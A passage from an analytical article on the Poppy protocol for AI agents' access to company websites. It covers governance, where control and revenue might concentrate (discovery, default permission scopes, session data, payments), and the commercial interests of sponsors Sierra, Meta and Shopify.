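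Poppy is still young, and a small group can correct a new specification faster than a committee can. Draft 0.1 needed several corrections. Anthropic controlled MCP for about 13 months before giving it to a foundation, whereas Google handed over Agent2Agent within a few months. The case for a foundation gets stronger as companies build on version 1.0, because each incompatible change then costs more people money.

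A foundation would make it harder for Sierra or Meta to change the rules alone, or to keep the protocol's name if they fell out with the other participants. Participants still wouldn't be equal, because large companies can pay engineers to attend every meeting and write most of the proposals.

### Where the money could settle

Neely argues that open standards are usually free to use, but that the money tends to go to whoever controls the things around them, so a protocol can be "free to adopt and still be expensive to rely on". Neely wrote this on 9 October, before seeing a specification, and gives no figures. The published design supports some parts of the argument and weakens others.

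**Discovery** is less centralised than Neely feared. Each company publishes poppy.json on its own domain, so nobody has to pay for a listing in a central Poppy directory. But the file helps only once an agent has chosen that company's website. If someone asks for "a warm jacket under $200", the agent's maker or a search service decides which shops the agent visits, and could charge shops to be included.

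**Default permissions** give power to whoever writes them for many companies. Shopify generates the file for all its shops, so the scopes it picks are the starting point for every merchant. The official instructions for AI coding tools could have a similar influence, because a developer who lets a tool write the file will probably keep the scopes it suggests. Neither arrangement is harmful in itself, and consistent scopes would make permission screens easier for customers to understand. Merchants should still find out whether they can change the scopes.

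**Being able to see sessions** is valuable to both companies and agent makers. A company can follow a customer across its own channels, while an agent's maker sees its users' visits to many companies. A supplier such as Sierra, which runs company agents for many clients, may also handle large numbers of these conversations, but its contracts and privacy law limit what it can do with them.

Payments could become another such point. Stripe helped write ACP and is a Poppy partner. poppy.md predicts that Stripe will decide how much ACP and Poppy overlap if Poppy gets a payment extension. Stripe would have good reason to make them compatible and to make sure both work well with Stripe.

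Neely also warns that a business can lose money without paying a toll to anyone. If agents compare offers in seconds, a familiar brand or a loyalty scheme counts for less, and the business may end up only supplying goods while the agent keeps the relationship with the customer. Poppy makes it easier for agents to compare shops, so it could add to this pressure. Refusing to join may not help much, because an agent can send its user to a competitor that has joined.

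### What Sierra, Meta and Shopify want from it

The sponsors promise companies an option between blocking agents and giving them full access. They also say that a company can support many agents by publishing once, and that its developers can reuse software they already have. BriefTea reports that Taylor tells companies they will be able to distinguish bots from people and see what agents do on their sites.

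These are real benefits, and earlier access methods provide few of them. The sponsors also have products to sell.

**Sierra** sells company agents. On the day it announced Poppy, it also promoted help for companies that want to "stay in control as personal agents arrive". Investors valued Sierra at $10 billion in late 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *Sierra launches Ghostwriter, a self-service AI agent builder* (2026). Ghostwriter lets clients build agents from plain-language instructions, with less help from Sierra's engineers. Poppy could bring such agents more work, but a company can instead offer only APIs or web pages and buy nothing from Sierra.

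**Meta** wants Muse to work at as many companies as possible. Poppy gives Muse a better case for access than an unidentified browser would have, but companies can still refuse it. For example, Amazon could publish a poppy.json and refuse Muse while admitting other agents.

**Shopify** wants merchants to sell through AI without leaving its systems. In *ai commerce at scale* (2026), Shopify announced UCP with Google and described connections to several AI services that merchants manage from their Shopify accounts. It also planned to let merchants on other platforms upload their product data to its catalogue once, and Shopify would then send the data to AI services. Digital Commerce 360 reported that Shopify presented this plan as a way to make its infrastructure the underlying layer for AI commerce. The commerce extension connects Poppy to UCP, so Shopify has a role in a purchase whether an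 agent starts with Poppy or UCP.

The sponsors' interests don't always match, which offers some protection. Meta benefits from broad access for agents, while Sierra's and Shopify's customers want control over that access. Sierra would find it hard to recommend Poppy to its clients if the protocol took too much power from companies. Small shops and individual users have less influence, because none of the launch partners exists mainly to represent them.

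A company can limit its dependence on all three by keeping its order lookups, approval rules and records in its own systems and using Poppy only to connect agents to them. If the terms become unfavourable or another standard becomes dominant, the company has to replace only the connection, not its returns service. Keeping a guest checkout and an ordinary website also lets customers reach the company without depending on any agent's maker.
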